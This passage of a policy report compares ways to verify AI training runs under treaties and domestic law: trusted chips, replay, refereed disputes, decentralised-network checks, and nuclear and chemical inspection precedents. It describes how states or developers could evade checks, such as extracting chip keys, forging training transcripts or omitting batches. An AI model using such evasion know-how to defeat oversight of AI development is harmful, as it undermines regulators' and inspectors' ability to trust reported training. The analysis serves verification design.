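A trusted execution environment, such as NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, is a protected area of a chip. The developer and the verifier each send encrypted data that only an agreed program on that chip can decrypt. The chip runs the program and signs the result with a secret key stored inside it. The verifier could then test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

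NVIDIA, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have all released or announced versions of trusted execution technology. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic and the non-profit group OpenMined, used it to run confidential safety tests. Open-source software can also produce simple certificates that record which code and data produced a model. A certificate shows only that one job took place, so a developer could delete an unwanted certificate or run another job without producing one. To prevent this, the chip would have to run only approved system software, as firmware logging also requires, and that software would have to record every job.

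Trusted execution can also replace the trusted cluster in a replay. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a system that records hashes during fine-tuning, then repeats randomly chosen parts of the work inside trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11–36%, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stored 179–304 gigabytes of records per 2,048 training examples.

Such a system may suit a company that rents chips from a cloud provider and wants to check the provider's work. A state that owns the chips has much more opportunity to attack them. It can open a chip, measure its power use or feed it faulty signals until the secret key leaks. With the key, it can sign certificates for work that never happened. Much weaker attackers have succeeded against similar technology. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. In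 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's trusted execution features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware.

As with firmware logging, the maker could also help its own government cheat, here by giving it a copy of the keys. Open designs would make the maker easier to check, because inspectors could compare finished chips with the published design and outside experts could look for flaws. The verifier could also take over the right to approve system software. But the owner could still attack a chip in its own building, so inspectors would have to guard the hardware. Baker and colleagues also expect that security work might slow the chips or delay their release.

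One possible advantage of trusted execution over replay and proofs is that makers could build chips that run only with a licence that expires, so chips in a hidden data centre would soon stop working. This would require tamper-proof chips, which do not yet exist. It would also let the licence issuer shut down a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement.

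### The methods side by side

| Method | Cost | Secrecy | What the verifier trusts | Maturity | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on a trusted cluster | A small share of the run's computing, plus hundreds or thousands of chips for the cluster | Weights and data enter a shared cluster | The cluster, and tests for forged transcripts | Tested on small models; rival states have not built a shared cluster | Most declared training with recorded data; reinforcement learning untested at scale |
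| Proof of every step | About 5 × 10⁵ times the cost of training | Hides weights and data; usually reveals the model's design | Mathematics and the circuit | 10 million weights for full training; 13 billion for LoRA steps | Small models and LoRA |
| Sampled proofs with hashes and network evidence | Estimated 2–10% of the run | Hides weights, data and most of the design | Mathematics, the circuit and the network evidence | A design; proof of concept estimated at 36 months | Dense pre-training in one data centre |
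| Proof about a finished model | Estimated at minutes per test | Hides the weights | Mathematics and the circuit | Parts measured; estimates up to 13 billion weights | None; tests only the resulting model |
| Trusted execution | 11–36% in one fine-tuning system | Good if the chip is secure | The chip's maker, and that the owner has not broken the chip | On sale, but probably not secure against a state | Potentially any; one system demonstrated on fine-tuning |

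## Verification methods from decentralised machine-learning networks

Some companies train AI models on computers that belong to strangers. Anyone with suitable chips can join the companies' networks over the internet and earn money, often in cryptocurrency, for the computing they contribute. One such company, Gensyn, says on its page about *Verde*, its verification system, that it aims to create a global free market in computing for machine learning.

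The strangers doing the training have an incentive to cheat. A lazy one might stop early and hand back an approximate result, and a malicious one might plant a backdoor. The client usually lacks the chips to check the work by repeating it, which is why it hired strangers. Zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation, and most chips don't support trusted execution.

The client is in a similar position to a treaty inspector, but it chose the data, starting weights and settings itself, and only needs to know whether the provider used them. An inspector gets all of these from the party being inspected.

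### How Verde settles a dispute

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had developed the idea for ordinary computer programs. The client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee finds out which provider is wrong. This takes so little computing that the client can act as the referee.

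Suppose a job has 8,000 steps, and each provider saves a checkpoint every 400 steps:

1. The providers send the referee hashes of their final weights, which differ.
2. They send the hashes of their 20 checkpoints. These agree at step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
3. Both rerun those 400 steps and hash their weights every 20 steps. The hashes agree at step 2,520 and differ at step 2,540.
4. Both rerun those 20 steps and hash the weights after each one. The first difference comes after step 2,532.
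5. Each provider lists every operation in step 2,532 in an agreed order, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee looks for the first entry that differs.

If the two entries list different operations, the referee checks which one the client's model calls for. If the inputs differ, each provider has to prove that its input came from the last agreed checkpoint or from the output of an earlier operation. The referee repeats the operation only if the same inputs led to different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model, and even the largest operations in a language model break down into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

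In this example, the search makes each provider rerun about 5% of the job. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would cut this to about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion weights it would raise storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

An honest provider always wins a dispute over the result, however many dishonest ones it faces. But if every provider cheats, the referee accepts a false result. The client also has to pay for the job at least twice.

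### Making different chips agree

The search works only if two honest providers get exactly the same weights. Otherwise their hashes would differ at the first checkpoint, and the referee would be judging a rounding difference. Providers in a decentralised network use many types of chip, so matching their results is harder than the exact repetition on identical chips described earlier.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposed an early solution to the small differences in results between chips. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless it becomes suspicious, in which case it asks an auditor to repeat the whole run. The trainer calculates with about 16 digits and rounds to about 7 after each layer of the model, which removes most of these differences. Rounding doesn't remove a difference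 when the trainer's and auditor's results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.1251 and 0.1249 round to 0.13 and 0.12 at two decimals. The trainer records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million. They tested three types of NVIDIA chip, and the two chips in each pairing produced identical models. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding record for GPT-2 took up 18 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

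This record would be far too large for a frontier model. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, so the record took up about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need a record of about 500 petabytes, over a thousand times the size of 100 full checkpoints. A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding in the close cases to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives it little room to manipulate the model, because every model it could reach that way still comes from the agreed data and settings.

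Gensyn's alternative is RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that needs no record. It builds on earlier work such as Microsoft's *RepDL*, which also makes results independent of the order of additions. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products. RepOps lets a chip calculate these sums in parallel, but always adds the terms within each sum in the same order. The next table gives the extra time this took in *Verde*'s tests.

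| Model | Chip | Answering questions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning only) |

These figures are much higher than the 1.6–8.2% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured for exact repetition on one type of chip. The tests aren't directly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from having to match results across hardware. The 2025 version also worked only on one chip at a time and only with 32-bit numbers, while large developers train on thousands of chips and often use shorter numbers to save time. Gensyn claims in its current documentation that results are identical across different hardware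 and different ways of dividing the work, but warns that some records made with earlier versions may not reproduce on version 0.8.0. A treaty body that wanted to replay a run years later would therefore have to preserve the exact software along with the data.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 scheme, imitates the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor and adds no work for the trainer. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers into NVIDIA chips to discover how the chips add. An A100 adds eight products to the running total and then the other eight, whereas an H100 adds all sixteen at once. Their imitation matched the chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They have not yet reproduced a whole model or a run spread over many chips. An ordinary processor is also slow, though that would matter little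 to a referee who has only one operation to repeat.

Exact repetition is also becoming useful for purposes other than detecting cheating. In reinforcement learning, the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them often round differently, which makes faults hard to trace. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) aligns the two but slowed training by 25% on one server with eight H100s. If developers adopt such tools for their own purposes, verifiers will need to ask less of them.

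### What live networks check

Gensyn uses Verde in Judge, a service in which AI models evaluate results and outsiders can check the evaluations. It has also packaged RepOps for wider use, but Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe the package as reproducing a model's answers, not its training. For training, Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* suggests a method very close to Shavit's replay, except that the blockchain would pick the segment and a second provider would repeat it. The penalty for cheating would be far larger than the payment for the job.

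Networks that already train models with strangers use checks that take less computation than re-execution. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Gauntlet, in which each participant trains on its own chips and submits an update to the shared model. A validator measures the model's prediction error on random text before and after applying the update, and the difference is the participant's score. Scores determine payment and which updates enter the model. Gauntlet doesn't check whether participants followed instructions. It is meant to reward those who find better ways to train, such as processing more data than required, which strict replay would treat as a violation.

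Gauntlet also assigns each participant its own data. If an update improves the model's predictions on random text as much as on the assigned text, the participant probably copied someone else's work or ignored the assignment. This check relies on the same effect as the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues. In a live run training a model with 1.2 billion weights, the validators could compare only five participants per round, and made quicker checks on others. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system could still accept one harmful update before downgrading its sender.

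*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that used the same method. Participants, who each contributed at least eight B200 chips, together trained one model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant's model did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. The run is good evidence that scoring and payment kept the contributions useful overall, but it does not show what any one participant did.

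Prime Intellect used hashes to check individual participants during reinforcement learning. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), strangers' computers generated the answers that a model with 32 billion weights learned from, which took about four fifths of the computing, and a trusted cluster did the training. The strangers' software committed to the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed it by about 1%. A trusted validator then ran a random sample of the finished answers through the correct model and compared the values, allowing for rounding.

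Checking a finished answer takes one pass, so it can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, and it typically took less than a minute. It also avoids the difficulty of regenerating answers word for word. Other checks looked for signs that a smaller model had written the text or that a participant had picked easy questions. Participants who failed lost a deposit and their place in the network.

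Gensyn argues that this kind of hash would fail for training because small differences grow from step to step until the results of honest runs no longer resemble each other. None of these live systems re-executes training steps. The nearest public example is the leaderboard that Liu and Sharma opened in 2026 for researchers to certify their own runs with the records and replays described earlier.

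### What could carry over to states

The dispute search could help when a replay fails and the developer denies cheating. Existing proposals send such cases to an investigation, which could turn into an argument about whose computers were right. With a search, both sides would rerun the segment on their own machines and compare results to find the first operation on which they differed. A simple processor that both sides could inspect would then repeat that operation. The search could also identify the faulty machine when the three clusters in *A system overview* disagree.

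Verde would not remove the need for a secure place to run the replay, and the referee would see the list of operations, which reveals the model's design. More seriously, Verde only settles whether someone carried out a given job correctly, so a developer with a well-made spoofed transcript would win the dispute. Clients in a decentralised network don't face this problem because they supply the data themselves.

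Reproducible operators look easier to transfer to treaty verification, although states may not need the kind with the highest overhead. A trusted cluster could use the same type of chip as the developer, which would keep the overhead closer to 5% than to 67%. Operators that work across hardware would be more useful if each side insisted on its own chips. Software that imitates the developer's chips, such as Hawkeye, might eventually let a verifier use its own hardware without slowing the developer, but only if it can reproduce whole training steps.

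Gauntlet's scoring would do little to help verify a treaty, because an update trained on forbidden data may improve the model a great deal and would then earn a high score. The INTELLECT-2 check is more promising, especially for inference-only verification and for accounting for the compute used to answer users' questions. The validator would still need a copy of the model, so if the model is secret, the validator would have to run inside a trusted cluster.

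Decentralised networks also depend on conditions that states would struggle to reproduce. Refereed delegation assumes that at least one provider is honest, which is plausible when a client can choose among many unrelated providers with no reason to protect one another. A frontier developer, however, trains its model once, on its own chips. Hiring a second company to repeat the run would double the cost, and the two companies could cheat together if they answered to the same government. Under a treaty, the verifier would have to be the honest party, working on machines it trusts.

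Secrecy is a further obstacle. Verde's referee has access to the training data, and INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B both published their models. Srivastava and colleagues note that for a closed model, their scheme works only with auditors whom the trainer allows to see the weights. A state might refuse to show its weights to any foreign auditor.

Financial penalties would be the hardest feature for a treaty to copy. A network can require a deposit and confiscate it automatically if it detects cheating, so it needs to check only a small share of the work. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a network with a 1% chance of catching a cheat must impose a loss of more than 99 times the gain. That is feasible when the gain is the payment for a small job. No one holds a deposit from the United States or China worth 99 times a strategic lead in AI, so a treaty would need a much higher chance of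 detection.

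## What arms control shows about declarations and sampled inspections

For decades, some states have let foreign inspectors into very sensitive sites. Replay proposals use the same method as these inspections. A state declares what it has, inspectors check a sample of the declaration, and if something looks wrong, they may ask to visit a site the state didn't declare. In replay, the training transcript is the declaration and the replayed segments are the sample.

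### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the IAEA. The procedure at declared sites, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes it, has four steps:

1. The state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites, along with its design.
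2. Operators keep accounts of the material. When certain materials arrive, operators must declare them and hold them for a set time, so that inspectors can check them at short notice.
3. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material.
4. If the figures don't add up, the IAEA asks for an explanation, measures again or requests a special inspection.

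The IAEA tries to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", the amount it estimates a bomb requires. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection.

Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state could take 8 kilograms by emptying four cans or by removing a tenth of the contents of 40. To have a 90% chance of finding an empty can, inspectors must check about 219 cans, but a rough weighing is enough. To have the same chance of finding a can that is a tenth short, they need to check only 27, but with precise instruments. The same arithmetic applies to replayed segments of a training run.

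The significant quantity is based on physics, although critics say that a bomb could need only an eighth to half as much material. A limit on training compute has a weaker basis because the size of a run is only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

The IAEA sets its inspection intervals at one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can detect a theft before the state finishes a weapon. Monthly inspections could be too infrequent for AI, since a hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a large training run between them. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can still account for it, whereas a state can copy a finished model without limit.

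### The programmes that declarations missed

After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon. Part of its secret programme operated in buildings next to declared facilities that IAEA inspectors visited. The inspection agreements were designed to cover declared material, and negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find and report anything else. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under agreements of this kind.

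Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under these inspections. The states that cheated did so elsewhere. This evidence is the most relevant to replay, which also checks only what a state declares.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force at the end of 2024. The agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, but it could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states.

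Environmental sampling works because handling uranium leaves particles behind. The IAEA reported that inspectors in Iran, from 2019, found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places. In May 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* linked two of these places and another undeclared location to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were evidence of work done more than fifteen years earlier. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If a state erased its chips' memory and removed the chips, the empty building would reveal little about what they had computed.

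Inspectors also need to know where to look. The IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities in four states. Baker found that tips from intelligence agencies were the main prompt for the investigation in three of them. In the fourth, Iraq, the IAEA had special powers from the UN Security Council.

Finally, the system depends on continued access. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). The next month it stopped all field verification there because of the military conflict. By June it had resumed only a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). A replay inspectorate that lost access would still hold the hashes of old transcripts, but it could not make the state reveal the transcripts.

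### Routine and challenge inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary industry as well as weapons. Member states submit detailed declarations each year about plants that work with certain chemicals, according to guidance from the UK's energy department, DESNZ. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visits some of the plants to check the declarations. The OPCW had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015), and it normally plans about 240 a year.

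OPCW inspections are a good precedent for inspecting domestic companies under a treaty, since chemical firms also have trade secrets and make products with both civil and military uses. However, AI companies would have to give inspectors more access for replay, because inspectors would repeat part of a company's most valuable process, while OPCW inspectors confirm what a plant makes.

The convention lets a member with serious suspicions about another member request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects a site in that country. No member has ever requested one, although the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba has accused the United States. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched air strikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons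 Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Investigative bodies that states created for the purpose did establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria.

A state that accuses another may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and it loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. This probably helps explain why states hesitate to request inspections. Random replay avoids the problem at declared data centres, because choosing a run at random doesn't imply an accusation. The problem would remain for suspected secret data centres.

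### Counting warheads at short notice

Arms-reduction treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set small annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. Under New START, the last of these treaties, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. In a "Type One" inspection, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calls it, the inspecting side chose one missile at short notice. The host then opened the missile's front end, with a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

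Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the treaty's first year, each side used all 18 of its permitted inspections, and the two sides exchanged 1,800 notifications of events such as a bomber leaving its home country for more than a day. If one missile in ten had carried an undeclared warhead, 18 random checks would have had an 85% chance of finding at least one, compared with 17% if one in a hundred had.

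In arms control, as in replay, the state commits to its list before the inspectors choose what to check. But counting objects under a cover is far simpler than repeating a computation, and missile bases, unlike many data centers, don't serve civilian customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, which would recreate some of this separation between military and civilian activity.

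The missile treaties could also tolerate slow detection. The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively considers American monitoring adequate, because five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. In AI, a five-year delay would span several generations of models.

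Two of the treaties also offer a precedent for the guards and network taps in recent AI verification designs. Teams of 30 monitors lived beside missile assembly plants, watching the perimeter and checking every exit large enough for a banned missile. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and wasn't very useful. Monitoring an AI data centre would be harder, because someone can send a model out over a network cable.

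The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia then rejected American efforts to restart them and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that, before the treaty expired, Russia offered to keep its main numerical limits for another year without verification. *The Aftermath* also quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, when there were no inspections.

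### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

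If seismographs had left 20 events a year unexplained and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 35% chance. Better evidence about which events to inspect might have mattered more than the choice between three and seven inspections.

States negotiating replay would face the same kind of choice when they set the number of segments, the tolerance and the acceptable rate of false alarms. Engineers can calculate what each setting would detect, but governments have to decide whether that is enough. Opponents can also exploit real technical doubts. In the test-ban debate, they argued that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, and tended to assume that this would be easy. Opponents of a replay treaty could likewise assume that unproven ways to forge a transcript would be easy to use.

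Sensors eventually made nuclear tests easier to detect. An international network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the comprehensive test ban signed in 1996 has never entered into force. An explosion sends waves through the ground that stations in other countries can record. A training run produces heat and uses power, but so does every other job in a data centre.

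### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no standing international verification regime. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain part of why verification is difficult. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the surrounding plant may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Talks on a verification protocol also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

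AI chips have the same main problem as fermenters, but large collections of chips are much easier to find and count. If developers learned to train frontier models at small, scattered sites, the chips would become harder to track, more like fermenters.

### Learning only yes or no

Inspectors under New START could count warheads, but inspectors under a future dismantlement treaty would have to confirm that each object is a real warhead without learning its design, which is one of a state's most closely guarded secrets. An information barrier is a device that measures the object but shows the inspector only a pass or fail. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) gives two examples of what such a device might check: the total mass of plutonium and the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Information barriers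 are the closest precedent for confidential replay, in which a trusted cluster would report only whether a training segment matched.

American and Russian laboratories worked together on information barriers, but *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that flaws hidden in the electronics or software could leak secrets to the inspectors or let a fake warhead pass. The criteria for accepting a warhead also have to be broad to avoid revealing too much, which makes fakes easier to build. Replay has a similar trade-off in its tolerance ε.

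Later designs compare the object with a warhead already known to be genuine. In a protocol by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, the comparison uses no electronics that could hide a back door. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version with film:

1. The host exposes two films in advance with the negative of the genuine warhead's radiation image and seals them in boxes.
2. The inspector decides at random which film goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the object under test.
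3. Both objects are exposed to radiation, which adds a positive image to each negative.
4. If the objects match, both films come out a uniform grey, and neither contains a picture.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare one film to match it, but there would be only an even chance that the inspector put that film behind the fake. Over five rounds, the inspector would catch the host about 97% of the time. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested key parts of the protocol on simple objects. The test confirmed that objects matched without revealing their shape or composition.

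Comparing a warhead with a reference verifies it only if the reference is genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) therefore treats joint custody of the reference as essential. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, since a state is unlikely to fill its arsenal with fakes. The nearest equivalent in re-executing a training run is a snapshot of the weights taken from a working chip at a random moment.

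Confidential replay is also much harder to build than the warhead test, which makes one physical comparison with simple equipment. A replay cluster has to run the developer's own software on complex chips. Even the warhead methods are still at the laboratory stage.

### How closely AI resembles each case

The next table gives a rough comparison. The times are judgements about how long a violation would take to matter, not measurements.

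| Case | Can inspectors count it? | Time before a violation matters | Civil and military uses | What inspectors could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes, by weight and radiation | Weeks to months | Share materials and equipment | Centrifuge designs |
| Chemical weapons | Partly, because many ingredients are ordinary products | Probably months | Share plants and ingredients | Trade secrets |
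| Deployed missiles | Yes, one by one | Years | Mostly separate | Warhead designs |
| Underground tests | Usually, from seismic signals | Months to years | Mostly separate | Military sites |
| Biological weapons | Hardly at all | Possibly weeks | Share almost everything | Trade secrets and defensive research |
| Large training runs | Chips yes, runs only through records | Days to months | Often share a data centre | Models, data and training methods |

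Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI verification because he thinks that if researchers can develop private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, the remaining problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have handled. When he wrote in 2023, the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, though few states had seriously tested them. He expected chip inspections to cost no more than roughly what states accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA had about 150 million dollars for nuclear inspections in 2022.

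Nuclear verification also grew in stages. IAEA inspections first covered only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and began to cover undeclared ones after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection.

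Legal form affected how fast these changes spread. The IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, but wider inspection powers needed ratification by each state, which took years longer and is still incomplete. A replay treaty that listed its permitted tests in the text would face the same delay whenever researchers discovered a new way to forge a transcript and the treaty needed a new test to detect it.

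## Uses of replay in domestic regulation

A regulator can check a company on its own territory without the kind of continuing consent that IAEA inspectors need from a host government. Shavit notes that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties, and that they often require organisations to keep records that prove compliance, as with financial transactions. A check too weak to use between rival states may therefore be enough for domestic regulation.

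### What a regulator can rely on

A regulator could order large developers to keep their checkpoints, random seeds and data order for some years, and treat a missing record as an offence. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many chips the developer used and for how long, and the regulator can compare this with the developer's training transcript. Employees could also provide evidence of forgery, because forging a transcript for a large run would probably take several engineers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, protects some employees who report violations.

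A regulator also has less need for a cluster that both sides trust. Its staff could watch the company repeat a segment of the training run on the company's own chips, so the weights would never leave the building. The company could tamper with those chips to hide a violation, but it would then risk committing a second offence.

The larger the penalty, the less often the regulator must catch cheating to deter it. Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would save €60 million by under-reporting a training run. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fine could reach €600 million. By the deterrence formula given earlier, cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 60/(60 + 600), or about 9%. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per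 violation, so with a gain of $60 million and no other loss, the chance of detection would have to exceed 98%. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the loss, but even an accurate check may fail to deter cheating if the penalty is small.

Domestic rules also tend to depend on simpler facts, often just a total such as the number of operations used to train a model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking only such totals would not stop rival states from developing AI in secret. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise separate transparency towards the US government from verification technology, which they want for agreements between parties that distrust each other.

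### Claims that replay could test

Frazier and Reddie (2025) note in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use computing power as a proxy for risk. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and SB 53's is 10²⁶.

For a model that uses all its weights for every token, a regulator can estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

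because processing a token takes about two operations per weight and calculating the gradient takes about four more. Suppose a developer reports a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. That makes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. If the developer really used 20 trillion tokens, the total was 1.2 × 10²⁵ and it should have notified the Commission. To hide this, it has to leave a quarter of the real run out of its transcript. If it drops a quarter of the batches from every segment, almost any replayed segment should fail. If it drops them all from a few segments, the jumps in the weights should show the regulator which ones to replay.

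The Commission could focus most of its effort on models declared slightly below the threshold, since a developer that reports 4 × 10²⁵ operations is already subject to the duties and has little reason to lie about the total. It would also need records of more than the main run, because the Act's recitals count computing spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data, which replaying the main run would not reveal.

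Replay could also test claims about data and procedure:

| Claim | Where it arises | What replay could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | The declared steps and model size lead to the recorded weights | Undeclared runs, and computing outside the main run |
| Training method and settings | AI Act technical documentation | The declared method gives the recorded result | Whether the developer had good reasons for its choices |
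| Type and origin of the data | AI Act technical documentation and public summary | The declared batches were probably the ones used | Whether the stated origin is true, and small additions |
| Results of safety tests | Statements about catastrophic risk under SB 53 | The tested weights came from the declared run | Whether the tests were good ones |

Frazier and Reddie would rather regulate according to how people use a model and whether its training data suit that use. Replay would matter more under such a law, because a regulator can estimate how much computing a developer used from chip records but has few other ways to confirm which data the developer used. The regulator would have to combine replay with the checks on data described earlier.

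### What authorities can now demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

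These powers might cover a replay. The Commission could request checkpoints and training logs as further information, and argue that repeating a segment of the training run is part of an evaluation. But the Act doesn't specifically require providers to save checkpoints or make training repeatable, and a provider could answer that the records no longer exist.

American state laws reach less far into the training process. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and the state's attorney general can sue over false statements. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

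California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Rules like these could indirectly help replay, because a company has more reason to open its training records to an auditor that the state can remove from its register.

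No known law, technical standard or published audit contract requires anyone to re-execute part of a training run. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, enforcement relies on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. Auditors have also had other priorities. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

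Some new proposals concern facts that replay could not verify. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would have companies tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models. Replay could not show whether a person or an AI system wrote a training program, because running the program again gives the same weights either way.

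### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
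2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

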